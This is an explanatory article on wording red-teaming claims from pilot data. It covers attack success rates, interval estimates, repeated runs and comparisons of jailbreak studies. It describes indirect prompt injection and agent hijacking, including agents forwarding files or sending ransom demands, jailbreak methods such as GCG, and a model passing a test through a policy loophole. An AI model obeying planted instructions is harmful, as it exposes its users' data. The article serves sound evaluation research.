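# Attack success rate, vulnerability and robustness: wording claims from pilot data in AI safety reports

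## How a test result becomes a claim

Adversarial testing, which most people in the field call red teaming, means attacking an AI system to learn how it can go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. Developers test their own models this way, government institutes test models they did not build, and both publish results.

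Red teamers used to report mainly examples, such as a prompt that worked or a file that the system should not have sent. As Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), they increasingly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a person or program judged successful. Authors usually also call the system "vulnerable" if attacks succeeded and "robust" if few or none did.

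Describing a test result as an attack success rate, a vulnerability or robustness makes a claim that goes beyond the test itself. The claim goes furthest beyond the evidence when the test was a pilot, a small trial to learn whether an evaluation works and how to design the full one. A pilot may have a dozen test cases, unchecked scoring and untuned attacks. Its result is still a percentage, which doesn't show whether it came from 24 attempts or 250,000.

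### The parts of a test

An assistant that reads a person's email and acts on it is an agent. A language model chooses actions (send, open, delete), software carries them out, and the results go back to the model, which chooses again. The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of documents as one body of text, so an attacker can write an instruction into a document and wait for the agent to read it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and they call it agent hijacking when the agent obeys. The attacker needs no direct access to the agent, and the victim is often the agent's user. Vassilev and colleagues list several cases, including an assistant that forwards chosen emails to an attacker's inbox and one that forwards the malicious message to every contact.

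A tester turns such a story into a scenario, which is a single written test situation. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a common design from AgentDojo, an open-source framework that researchers at ETH Zurich built. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious injection task. While working on the user's request, the agent encounters data that contains the attack. If the agent completes the injection task, CAISI counts it as hijacked. The injection tasks vary widely in how much they would harm a victim. One sends an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, while another emails out the user's five largest files, deletes the originals and sends the user a ransom demand.

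A run is one execution of one scenario on one system in one configuration. Testers repeat scenarios because a language model may respond differently to the same input the next time. Publications use different terms, so an author who writes "24 runs" has to define "run". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, uses "task" for a scenario and "trial" for a run. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the body formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, uses "test item" for a scenario and "testing run" for the whole set of evaluations a model goes through.

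The harness is the software that sets up scenarios, runs the system, and records and scores what happens. It can fail independently of the agent. CAISI's staff spent several days improving and extending AgentDojo, which included fixing bugs in its default scenarios. If a bug keeps a planted document from reaching the agent, the run ends without a hijacking and gets the same final score as a run in which the agent read the planted instruction and ignored it.

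A judge, which may be a simple rule, another language model or a person, then labels each attempt a success or a failure. Anthropic distinguishes two things a judge might examine, the transcript (the full record of a run) and the outcome (the state of the environment when the run ends). A flight-booking agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the database contains no reservation. Rules can also mislabel an attempt. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking test as written by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the user a better result. A flag from the judge is therefore only a reason to investigate. An unwanted outcome is a verified effect once somebody has confirmed it from records of what the system did.

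These counts mean little without a threat model, a statement of who attacks, with what access, knowledge and effort, and for what goal. CAISI hijacked an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time with the strongest attack already in AgentDojo, and 81% of the time with the strongest of several new attacks that its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed against that model. Making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate on a set of five injection tasks from 57% to 80%. In both comparisons the agent stayed the same, and the rate rose because the attacker knew more about it or tried more often.

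### Describing, inferring and evaluating

The last step is the report, where someone turns the counts into sentences. Official guidance gives little help here. NAAIMES puts both red-team testing and the interpretation of results outside the scope of its document.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a hypothetical case to distinguish the kinds of claim an author can make. A research team tries a new jailbreak (a method of altering harmful requests so that a model complies with them) and an older one on the same system. The new jailbreak has an attack success rate of 0.65, and the older one has a rate of 0.40.

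"The judge marked 65% of the new method's attacks as successes, and 40% of the rival's" is a descriptive statement. It covers the attacks the team made, the settings it used and its judge's verdicts. It is true if the team counted correctly.

"Against this system, the new method would succeed more often than the rival on the harmful requests that attackers bring" is an inferential statement. The team has observed only a sample, and it treats 0.65 as an estimate of a quantity it has not observed, which statisticians call the estimand. The inference holds only if someone defines the wider population of requests and the tested requests represent it.

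"The new method is superior" is an evaluative statement, and so is "this system is safer" when the comparison is between two systems. More data alone will not settle it. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same two figures into a clinical trial, with 65% of patients alive after three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. A reader may accept that the difference would hold for other patients and still ask about side effects, cost and access before calling the treatment better. "Safer" leaves similar room. An agent that sends fewer innocuous emails to strangers but more often runs a stranger's script could have a lower attack success rate and be the worse one to own. (The paper's full argument is that many published comparisons of these rates fail, because the rates estimate different quantities or because the judge mismeasures them.)

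NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Even benchmark accuracy is an estimate, since a model's answers vary between attempts. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a selection of the wider set. In NIST's data, some pairs of models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. An author could then rank the two models on that test but would have no grounds for ranking them on similar questions in general.

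Validity is therefore a property of how somebody interprets a score, not of the test itself, a view that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes from the theory of measurement. An evaluator should state the intended inference and the conditions under which each step holds, and give evidence for those conditions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, lists the usual steps. An evaluator may extend a result to cases outside the test, take it as a sign of what the model can do, and apply it to different tasks or to a system in a different workplace. The evaluator may also make assumptions about how people will check the output and what will follow from its use. Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. In his example from legal research, a benchmark and a deployment study can each be sound and still leave a gap between their findings.

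Even describing a result takes some care. "The harness flagged six runs" and "the attacker hijacked the agent six times" both describe the same past runs, but the second is true only if the judge was right. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about agent benchmarks generally. An 82% score does not show 82% of the intended capability unless somebody has assessed the judging. The paper examined five widely used benchmark configurations and found that nobody had done this for any of them in a form its model could quantify. It recommends reporting that gap rather than assuming the judging is valid or making up a figure for its validity.

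### Terms that say more than the count

It is hard to use "attack success rate" as a pure description, because readers take a rate as a guide to what will happen next time, to other people's agents and under other people's attacks. "Vulnerability" is a claim about the system and its future attackers as well as the test runs. It means that a stated system has a weakness that an attacker under a stated threat model can exploit. "Robustness" is the strongest claim of the three, because it means that the system keeps to required behaviour across a stated class of attacks, including attacks that nobody has tried. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for the ability to withstand attacks, and they hold that a defence's effectiveness depends on unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones.

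Coverage of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shows how a test result becomes a claim. In a prompt injection test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 16.5% for the best model from another developer. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), this result becomes "the most robust model evaluated". The word "evaluated" limits the claim to the models tested, and the post adds that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, though blocking it in specific cases is getting much better. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, makes a bolder claim based on an attack success rate of zero against browser agents across 129 test scenarios.

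A result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios applies only to those scenarios and the configuration tested. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports zero across 129 environments for the earlier Opus 4.8 too, with the safeguards on and the model's "thinking" mode off. With thinking on, the rate per attempt was 0.5%, and without the safeguards it was 31.5%.

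The label given to a test result can change what the result seems to claim. Three successful attacks in 100 attempts could be reported as an attack success rate of 3% or a robustness score of 97%, but "robustness" also suggests something about attacks outside the 100. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score, in which higher is better, for attacks the company already knew about. Anthropic's summary of tests on Claude Sonnet 5 reports an improvement in "prompt injection robustness", which readers can interpret only if they know what the company measured.

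Defining a term like "robust" where it is used fixes much of this problem. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. CAISI calls some of the models "more robust", but explains in the same sentence that this means lower rates of attack success during the competition. Readers can therefore replace the term with its definition and get a descriptive statement.

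### A fictional email agent

In a fictional case, a team wants to know whether an email agent obeys instructions that an outsider has planted in documents. The team writes 12 scenarios. In each, a user asks for something ordinary, such as a summary of a contract, and the document contains an instruction to do something else, such as forward an invoice to an outside address. The team runs each scenario twice, for a total of 24 runs. The harness flags six of them, both runs of three scenarios.

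Somebody then reads the records and finds that in two of the scenarios without flags, the harness never delivered the planted text, so the agent had nothing to obey or resist. In two of the flagged scenarios, the agent had used its tools for the user's own task, and the judge wrongly flagged this as obedience to the attacker. In the one remaining flagged scenario, the records confirm that the agent followed the planted instructions in both runs.

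| | Scenarios | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| In the test | 12 | 24 |
| With a flag from the harness | 3 | 6 |
| With a flag, but legitimate tool use | 2 | 4 |
| Without delivery of the planted text | 2 | 4 |
| With delivery of the planted text | 10 | 20 |
| With a verified effect | 1 | 2 |

The team next switches on a filter meant to catch planted instructions before the agent reads them, and reruns the 10 scenarios in which the attack had worked. This time, none of the attacks succeeds. Somebody drafts the summary: "25% attack success rate; the agent is vulnerable; the filter makes it robust."

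Six is 25% of 24, but the six are flags, and calling the result an "attack success rate" presents it as an estimate of how attackers would fare. "The agent is vulnerable" generalizes from some runs to the agent itself. "The filter makes it robust" attributes the change between two small batches to the filter, then extends the result to attacks that the team never tried. Deleting the whole summary would also be a mistake, because the agent did obey an outsider twice, and whoever decides whether to connect it to a real mailbox needs to know that.

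## Pilot and engineering data: what they can show

The email team's trial exposed faults in its harness and its judge, and small trials are good at finding such faults. Whether the same 24 runs can also support a percentage depends on why the team did them, how it chose the scenarios and what it changed during the trial.

### Five reasons to run a test

A smoke test is a quick check of whether the equipment works at all, such as whether the harness starts, the planted document arrives and the log records entries. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent corrupt its own memory, instructions and settings. To check their monitoring software, Chen and colleagues ran 16 cases that paired four file operations (writing, renaming, deleting and changing permissions) with four kinds of file. The software recorded all 16. They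 left these cases out of their count of 55 attack runs because the cases show only that the software works.

An engineering run uses the real set-up, but its purpose is to build or repair that set-up. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) tested ways to stop a coding agent from leaking a secret. In one batch, the model supplied a file path without a leading slash, and the harness joined the path to a port number, which made an invalid web address. Singh and Srinivasa excluded eight runs, fixed the code, added a test for the bug and reran those cases. Counting the eight runs as failures would have understated the agent's ability to upload files. Smoke tests and engineering runs both produce engineering data, which is evidence about the test software and not about the model.

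A pilot prepares for a full evaluation. It can show how often the attack reaches the agent, how often two reviewers agree on a label, how long a run takes and how much results differ between scenarios. Researchers can also use it to compare measures. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pilot Studies*, a guide for social scientists, suggests including more outcome measures in a pilot than the main study has room for. An AI team could likewise score its pilot with three judges, check every label by hand and keep the best judge. Even a small pilot can establish that something happened, such as an agent forwarding an invoice to a stranger, if the records confirm it.

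In an exploratory study, researchers look for patterns they did not specify in advance, and the result is a hypothesis. Singh and Srinivasa tried a strict filter that let through only a few exact messages, and it blocked both attacks and both harmless uploads. They saw that the harmless uploads had failed because of how the agent wrote a line break, so they loosened the format rule and made four more runs, in which the uploads went through and the attacks did not. They label this result post hoc because they designed the new rule after seeing the failures it was meant to fix.

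In a confirmatory evaluation, the team fixes the tasks, scoring, sample size and analysis before seeing any results. Such an evaluation can support an estimate for untested cases, provided the tasks represent those cases.

One set of runs can serve several of these purposes, but not always at once. Suppose the email team reads its six flags, decides that the judge flags too much, and rewrites it. The team then needs fresh runs to measure the new judge's accuracy, because it wrote the new judge to fit the old runs.

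### What clinical researchers expect of a pilot

Clinical research has explicit rules for reporting pilots. CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist for randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) extends it to pilots. It defines a feasibility study as research into whether a future trial can be done, whether it should be done and how. A pilot is a feasibility study in which researchers carry out all or part of the future trial on a smaller scale.

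Under this definition, a study is not a pilot just because it is small. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* criticizes studies that were called pilots only because they had few patients or a single site, with no clear plan for a main study. An AI team makes the same mistake if it writes 12 scenarios, publishes the percentage as a pilot result and plans no main study.

Eldridge and colleagues expect researchers to choose a number of participants that suits the feasibility questions and to explain that choice. Researchers should also plan how they will decide what to do next, for example by setting criteria for going ahead, going ahead with changes or stopping. The email team could have decided beforehand to go ahead only if the attack reached the agent in at least 95% of runs. It reached the agent in 20 of 24 runs (83%), so under that rule the team would repair the harness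 first. This pilot result is complete and useful without an attack success rate.

The guideline advises against formal tests of whether a treatment works, because a pilot is usually too small for them. Many researchers run them anyway. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* cites a survey in which 21 of 26 pilots published in 2007 and 2008 reported such tests.

Researchers and review committees also want pilots to show whether a full study is worth running and how large it should be. Kraemer and colleagues warn against this in *Caution Regarding the Use of Pilot Studies to Guide Power Calculations* (2006). They think it will most likely lead researchers to abandon studies worth running and to make the studies they do run too small. They do not object to pilots run for other reasons.

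The same pilot can produce both errors. Suppose planted instructions work in 25% of all the scenarios a team might face, and the team tries 10 chosen at random. If it drops the project unless it sees at least two successes, it will drop a worthwhile evaluation about 24% of the time. Among the pilots that pass, the average success rate is about 31%, because the rule removes the low results. A team that plans around that average will plan too small a study. The number of cases needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference, so a team that expects a filter to cut the rate by 30 percentage points, when it really cuts it by 20, will run fewer than half the cases it needs.

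*Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* adds that a pilot cannot settle the size of the main study in any case, because the size depends on the effect researchers need to detect, which is mostly a matter of judgement. For the email agent, somebody has to decide whether a filter that stops one attack in ten is worth having, and more trial runs cannot settle that question.

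Not everyone would exclude effect estimates. *The statistical interpretation of pilot trials* sees some value in intervals around pilot effects, and in looser significance thresholds when the purpose is to find preliminary evidence that a treatment works. Even *Should treatment effects be estimated* accepts that ignoring information is normally unwise, though it would keep these estimates out of the formal decision to proceed unless researchers combine them with other solid evidence. The dispute is mainly over how much weight to give a pilot's figure. Either view allows an author to report the count with an interval that reflects its uncertainty.

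*Pilot Studies*, from the US National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health, lists attempts to assess a treatment's safety first among the common misuses of pilot studies. A harm that affects one person in 50 will usually not appear in a group of 12 patients.

### Cheap runs and expensive scenarios

This advice comes from a field in which every extra participant adds expense, delay and some risk to a person. Those constraints often don't apply to AI evaluations. Singh and Srinivasa's harness completed 410 runs in five and a half hours, using a model on local hardware and synthetic secrets. A tester can also reset the environment and give the same agent the same document with and without a filter, whereas a treated patient cannot become untreated again. If a full evaluation differs from a pilot only in having more runs, a team can often finish it by the next morning, so calling the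 study a pilot is a weak excuse for a small sample.

Repeating a scenario does not add new ones. Somebody has to write each scenario, make sure the attack reaches the agent and decide what counts as success. In a clinical trial, each new patient is another member of the population that the treatment is meant for. Running the same scenario again is more like retaking one patient's blood pressure. The clinical warning about small samples therefore applies to the number of scenarios in an AI evaluation.

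In some respects, sampling is harder for AI testers than for clinical researchers. Patients exist whether or not anyone runs a trial, and researchers can say who was eligible and where they recruited them. AI testers have no register of email attacks to sample from. They usually write the attacks themselves, and real attackers change theirs when a defence appears. The nearest equivalent to eligibility criteria is an account of who wrote the scenarios, what they based them on and which drafts they discarded.

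Because runs are easy to repeat, a team can also change the prompt, the judge or the task list and rerun everything until the number looks right. Only its logs will show the reruns, whereas a hospital could hardly repeat a clinical trial unnoticed. The model under test can change too. Singh and Srinivasa point out that the name they used for their model does not permanently identify its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A pilot and a full evaluation run a month apart could therefore test two different models under the same name.

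### An interval for a small count

An interval shows how much a count could mislead by chance alone. For a success rate, the Wilson interval is a good choice with small samples. If p is the observed share, n is the number of independent cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For six successes in 24 cases, the observed success rate p is 0.25. The numerator of the 95% Wilson interval is 0.330 ± 0.191 and the denominator is 1.160, so the interval runs from 12% to 45%. If the team repeatedly drew 24 independent cases from the same population and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

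So even if every flag were correct, the true success rate behind the "25%" could be anywhere from about one in eight to nearly one in two. Some flags were wrong, and the rate also depends on what is counted.

| What the email team counts | Count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a flag | 6 of 24 | 12% to 45% |
| Scenarios with a flag | 3 of 12 | 9% to 53% |
| Runs with a verified effect, where the attack arrived | 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% |
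| Scenarios with a verified effect, where the attack arrived | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The last two rows describe the same event, in which the agent obeyed one planted document in both runs. The row for scenarios is the better guide to how the agent would respond to other planted documents. Counting runs makes the interval narrower, but both runs gave the same result in all 10 scenarios, so the repeats added no information about other documents.

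Counting runs instead of scenarios can make the result look much more precise than it is. If the team runs each of the 10 scenarios 100 times and the same one succeeds every time, the count is 100 of 1,000. The formula then gives an interval of 8% to 12%, although the team still knows only that one scenario out of 10 succeeded.

### Why repeats are not independent

Statisticians measure the overlap between repeats with the intracluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if they always agree. When a team makes m runs of each scenario and N runs in all, they carry about as much information about the average scenario as

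N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs would. With 24 runs in pairs, that is 24 if ρ is 0, 16 if it is 0.5 and 12 if it is 1. At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs of 10 scenarios would be worth about 20, and no further repeats could push the figure above 20. Eleven new scenarios, run once each, would do more for the estimate than another thousand repeats.

A pilot can help to estimate the intracluster correlation (ρ), and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* lists this as one reason researchers may run one. A team can use a rough estimate of ρ to decide whether to repeat existing test items or write new ones.

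Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they measured false alarms. They ran an agent three times on each of 20 ordinary scenarios that contained no attack. One of their detectors, AIDE, which reports changed files, raised an alarm in 32 of the 60 runs. These were exactly the runs in which the agent legitimately updated its own files. A scenario that calls for such an update will tend to produce it each time, so its three runs are likely to give the same result.

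They kept the 53% as their point estimate but calculated the uncertainty by scenario. They drew 20 scenarios at random, with replacement, from the original 20, kept all three runs of each and calculated the rate. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which runs from 33% to 73%. A Wilson interval that treated the 60 runs as independent would run from about 41% to 65%. The difference in width suggests that the 60 runs held about as much information as 22 or 23 independent ones, close to the number of scenarios.

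Chen and colleagues also divided the 20 scenarios into four kinds of work, such as coding and general assistance. Each kind had 15 runs but only five scenarios, and they treat the rate for each kind as a description of what happened. Their 55 attack runs fall into 52 groups, so grouping those runs makes little difference. The right unit depends on how the team built the test, so an author has to work it out for each number.

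Repeated runs do matter when the question is about one scenario. If the email team wants to know how reliably its agent obeys one malicious contract, it should run that contract many times and count each run as an observation. It can then report how reliable that attack is, but not how well other attacks would work.

When a pilot has few scenarios, the choice of scenarios can also change which model does better. In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford course project, Ho had four models look for security flaws in a simulated business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the website's 11 known flaws, and Claude Haiku found 7. At the plant, Claude Haiku found 8 of 10, and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 2.

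Ho calls the study a pilot in the abstract and declines to rank the models. The analysis attributes 75% of the variation in safety scores to differences between models and 22% to the pairing of model and scenario. Each model attempted each scenario only once, so the 22% combines real differences in how well models suit particular scenarios with ordinary variation between runs. The study is good evidence for the more modest claim that a model that finds more flaws can also do more damage. Claude Haiku found the most flaws at the water plant, and during that run the plant passed only 17% of its checks for normal, safe operation.

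### What an interval leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for the chance variation in random sampling, so it requires a random sample. The email team wrote its 12 scenarios from its own ideas instead of picking them at random from the attacks that outsiders will send. If it had drafted 40 and kept the 12 that looked most likely to work, the formula would still give 12% to 45% for six flags in 24 runs, because it does not account for the 28 discarded drafts. A larger sample chosen the same way would only narrow the interval around the rate for the kinds of attacks this team tends to write.

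Leaving out scenarios after the runs causes the same problem. In Singh and Srinivasa's early pilot, seven attack scenarios ran twice each against an agent with no defences, and harm occurred in 7 of the 14 runs. Three scenarios never produced any harm. Dropping them would raise the same agent's harm rate from 50% to 88% (7 of 8 runs). Keeping them can also mislead, because a defence deserves no credit for stopping an attack that fails without it. Singh and Srinivasa keep all seven scenarios in the denominator and say that a zero for a scenario that never caused harm without defences is not evidence of prevention.

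A change of method partway through is harder to spot in the final figure. Suppose the email team gets one success in 12 runs with a strict judge, then switches to a lenient judge and gets five in the next 12. The total is again 6 of 24, or 25%, with an interval of 12% to 45%. But the success rate was 8% under the strict judge, which is outside that interval, and 42% under the lenient one. The pooled 25% doesn't estimate either rate, and it depends on when the team switched. Switching after 18 runs would probably have produced a different figure from the same agent and attacks.

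Changing the method is often the right thing to do in a pilot. Eldridge and colleagues describe a trial of early surgery in which patients needed medical clearance before they were randomized. After 11 patients, the researchers saw that people in the standard-care group were also getting early surgery, because medical clearance had put them on the operating list. They switched to randomizing patients at diagnosis, which improved the design of the later trial. The guideline asks researchers to report every important change and the reason for it, which lets readers see that the patients before and after the change were not in the same experiment.

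### How the word "pilot" disappears

Readers can take these limits into account only if they know the figure came from a pilot, and that label can be lost without anyone deciding to hide it. In the email team's log, each run has the tag "pilot", a harness version and a note that nobody has checked the judge. An analyst copies the totals into a table that has no room for the note, under the heading "ASR", for attack success rate. Whoever writes the abstract takes the number from the table: "We find a 25% attack success rate across 12 scenarios." A manager shortens this for the summary to "one in four attacks succeeds", which leaves out the scenarios as well. A journalist who reads only the summary writes that AI email assistants fall for a quarter of attacks, although the team tested only one agent.

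Each of these people shortened a sentence that was already a little too strong. Researchers call the result spin when it makes a study look stronger than it is, intentionally or not.

Under the CONSORT extension, authors should identify the study as a pilot or feasibility trial in the title, mainly so that others can find it in a search. The title is also where people are least likely to cut the label. A separate checklist for the abstract covers results for the pilot's own objectives and their implications for the future trial. An email team that followed it would write a summary that is hard to turn into a headline about a quarter of attacks: "In a pilot of 12 scenarios, the attack reached the agent in 10. We will repair delivery and revise the judge before estimating a success rate."

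### A report that keeps its data apart

Singh and Srinivasa show how much bookkeeping this takes. They gave an agent small coding jobs and planted text instructing it to leak a secret or alter a protected file. They compared five configurations: no controls; a guard that checks each request's destination; a sandbox that cuts off the network; the guard and sandbox together, with a mediator outside the sandbox to deliver approved requests; and the same combination with a check for lines copied from the secret file. Running seven attack scenarios and four harmless ones twice in each configuration should have produced 110 runs.

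The early pilot, which the paper calls historical, has 109 runs. One run left a folder but no record of what happened, so the paper gives the rate both ways, as 2 of 14 if that run was harmless and 3 of 14 if it was not. Another 40 runs, including the eight with the invalid address, are listed as exclusions with the reasons. Between versions 0.1 and 0.6 of the protocol, the definition of harm was widened and the fifth configuration was added. For these reasons, the paper does not present the pilot as a single preplanned experiment.

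They then froze the inputs and scoring and did two new sets of runs. One had 110 runs with the pilot's scenarios, and the other had 300 runs with 18 attack scenarios and 12 harmless ones. They kept the results from the pilot and both new sets separate.

| Attack runs with observed harm | Historical pilot | New 110-run set | New 300-run set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 |
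| Guard | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 2 of 13 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 |
| The same with a check for copied lines | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 |

The first two columns match almost exactly, which is good evidence that the procedure gives stable results. It is weak evidence about anything else, because the scenarios are the same. Both new sets are confirmatory only in their procedure, because they reuse tasks that Singh and Srinivasa had already explored. Singh and Srinivasa say that freezing the procedure does not make those tasks a fresh test.

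The bottom row shows a weakness that the pilot's scenarios could not reveal. The check for copied lines had a perfect record on those scenarios, but in the larger set it missed two leaks because the agent sent the secret value without the label that came before it in the file. Repeating the original seven scenarios, however many times, might not have exposed this. Singh and Srinivasa report that both leaks came from one scenario out of 18, rather than treating them as two separate failures. They had seen the same kind of leak in earlier runs, so the new set confirmed a weakness they already knew about.

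The paper's list of cohorts includes two of them twice, so adding up the column would count 92 runs twice. The paper also uses "pilot" for both the historical runs and the new set of 110, though it adds "historical" or "prospective" in most places where the difference matters. The word "pilot" does not appear in the title or abstract. Someone who reads only the abstract still learns most of what the word would have told them, because the abstract gives the size of each new set, describes the tasks as previously explored, and states that small studies of a single model do not establish general resistance to attack.

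## Attack success rate: the quantity the term names

The email team's flag rate is 25% whether the team counts runs or scenarios, but only because both runs of each scenario gave the same result. In most tests, the share of attempts that succeed differs from the share of goals the attacker reaches, and researchers call both the attack success rate.

### Attempts and goals

A goal is what the attacker wants in one test case, such as a forwarded invoice or an answer to a harmful request. Suppose a tester has n goals and makes K attempts at each. Let J(i, t) be 1 if the judge labels attempt t at goal i a success, and 0 if not. The per-attempt rate is

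(1/nK) × Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

and the per-goal rate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

where the maximum is 1 if at least one attempt at that goal succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an equivalent of the per-goal formula as a common definition of the attack success rate, and they point out that it is a fraction of goals and not of responses.

The per-attempt and per-goal rates can differ widely. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 10 goals. Against one system, one of the 10 attempts at each goal succeeds. Against a second system, all 10 attempts at one goal succeed and all attempts at the other goals fail. Both systems have a per-attempt rate of 10%, but the per-goal rate is 100% for the first and 10% for the second.

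The per-attempt rate estimates the chance that a typical attempt at a typical goal succeeds, which is useful to a company that wants to know how often its agent will obey malicious emails. The per-goal rate estimates the chance that an attacker with K attempts succeeds at least once. A company worried about one persistent fraudster needs this second rate.

Testers often stop working on a goal after the first success, which distorts the per-attempt rate. If a tester reaches one goal on the first attempt and fails to reach another in 100 attempts, the rate is one success in 101 attempts, or about 1%, even though the tester reached half the goals. The rate depends mostly on the hard goals because they account for most of the attempts.

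### What a rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a success rate is meaningful only as an estimate of a defined quantity, which they call the attack success probability. Defining it requires success criteria, which specify the outcomes that count as the unwanted behaviour; a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers want and how often each goal comes up; and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. It also requires a rule for combining attempts into a verdict on each goal.

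For the email agent, the success criterion might be that the agent sends a private file to an outsider. The goals might be the kinds of theft that fraudsters try on small firms, weighted by how often they try each. The conditions might be that the attacker is an outsider who knows which product the firm uses and can send up to 10 documents. Changing any of these changes the quantity, even if the agent stays the same.

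On this account, two rates are comparable if they meet the requirements of conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities behind the rates are worth comparing. A comparison of two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one fails this requirement, however many patients took part, because more people survive two years than three under any treatment. Measurement validity means that each test measures what it is supposed to measure. Judge error and a poor choice of goals can both threaten it.

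Chouldechova and colleagues found the second problem in a large jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, whose 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for the category of political activities on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's 10 requests against the company's policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers most of these requests may not be breaking the policy, so even a perfect count of its answers would not measure how often it does.

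The choice of goals also undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. If attacks on a model succeed more often with requests about adult content than with requests about crime, the model may be weaker on adult content, or the test's requests in that category may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if both sets of requests represent what users ask. Even then, the comparison shows which misbehaviour is more common in use, but doesn't show which safeguard is weaker in an absolute sense.

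### 392 samples against one

Their main case study concerns two attacks on Llama 2 13B, a chat model Meta released in 2023. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The paper that introduced Generation Exploitation reported a success rate of 0.89 for its method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that its method was more effective.

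For GCG, they optimized a string over 500 steps and then drew one response per request. For their own method, Generation Exploitation, they drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled on that one. So 0.31 estimates how often a single response succeeds, while 0.89 roughly estimates how often at least one response in 392 does. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, which would give GCG 392 of the 500 strings it produced during optimization and count a request as a success if any of them worked.

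They then tested how much the settings mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more of them went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which is enough to make at least one success likely in 49 tries.

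Sending an unmodified request repeatedly can also raise the attack success rate. Chu and colleagues gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline sent each unmodified request only once. On Llama 2 7B, that baseline succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests 50 times each, they got at least one success for 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, but most had scored below 60%, so repeating the unmodified requests would have beaten most of them.

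The comparison isn't exact. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge and an unusually high temperature of 2.0, so repetition may not explain the whole rise. Some of the requests, such as the political ones, were also harmless. But Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. Their strictest judge found no successes on Llama 2 7B with one response to each of 50 unmodified requests, but with 100 responses to each, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Nobody had validated that judge for this task, though an informal check by hand gave a similar figure, about 42%.

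All of these results come from small or old models, so they are outdated as evidence of how easily attacks succeed against current systems. The error in the comparison still applies to any model that an attack can sometimes break, because a method with 392 chances has an advantage over a method with one.

### How repetition raises the rate

If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

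1 − (1 − p)^K

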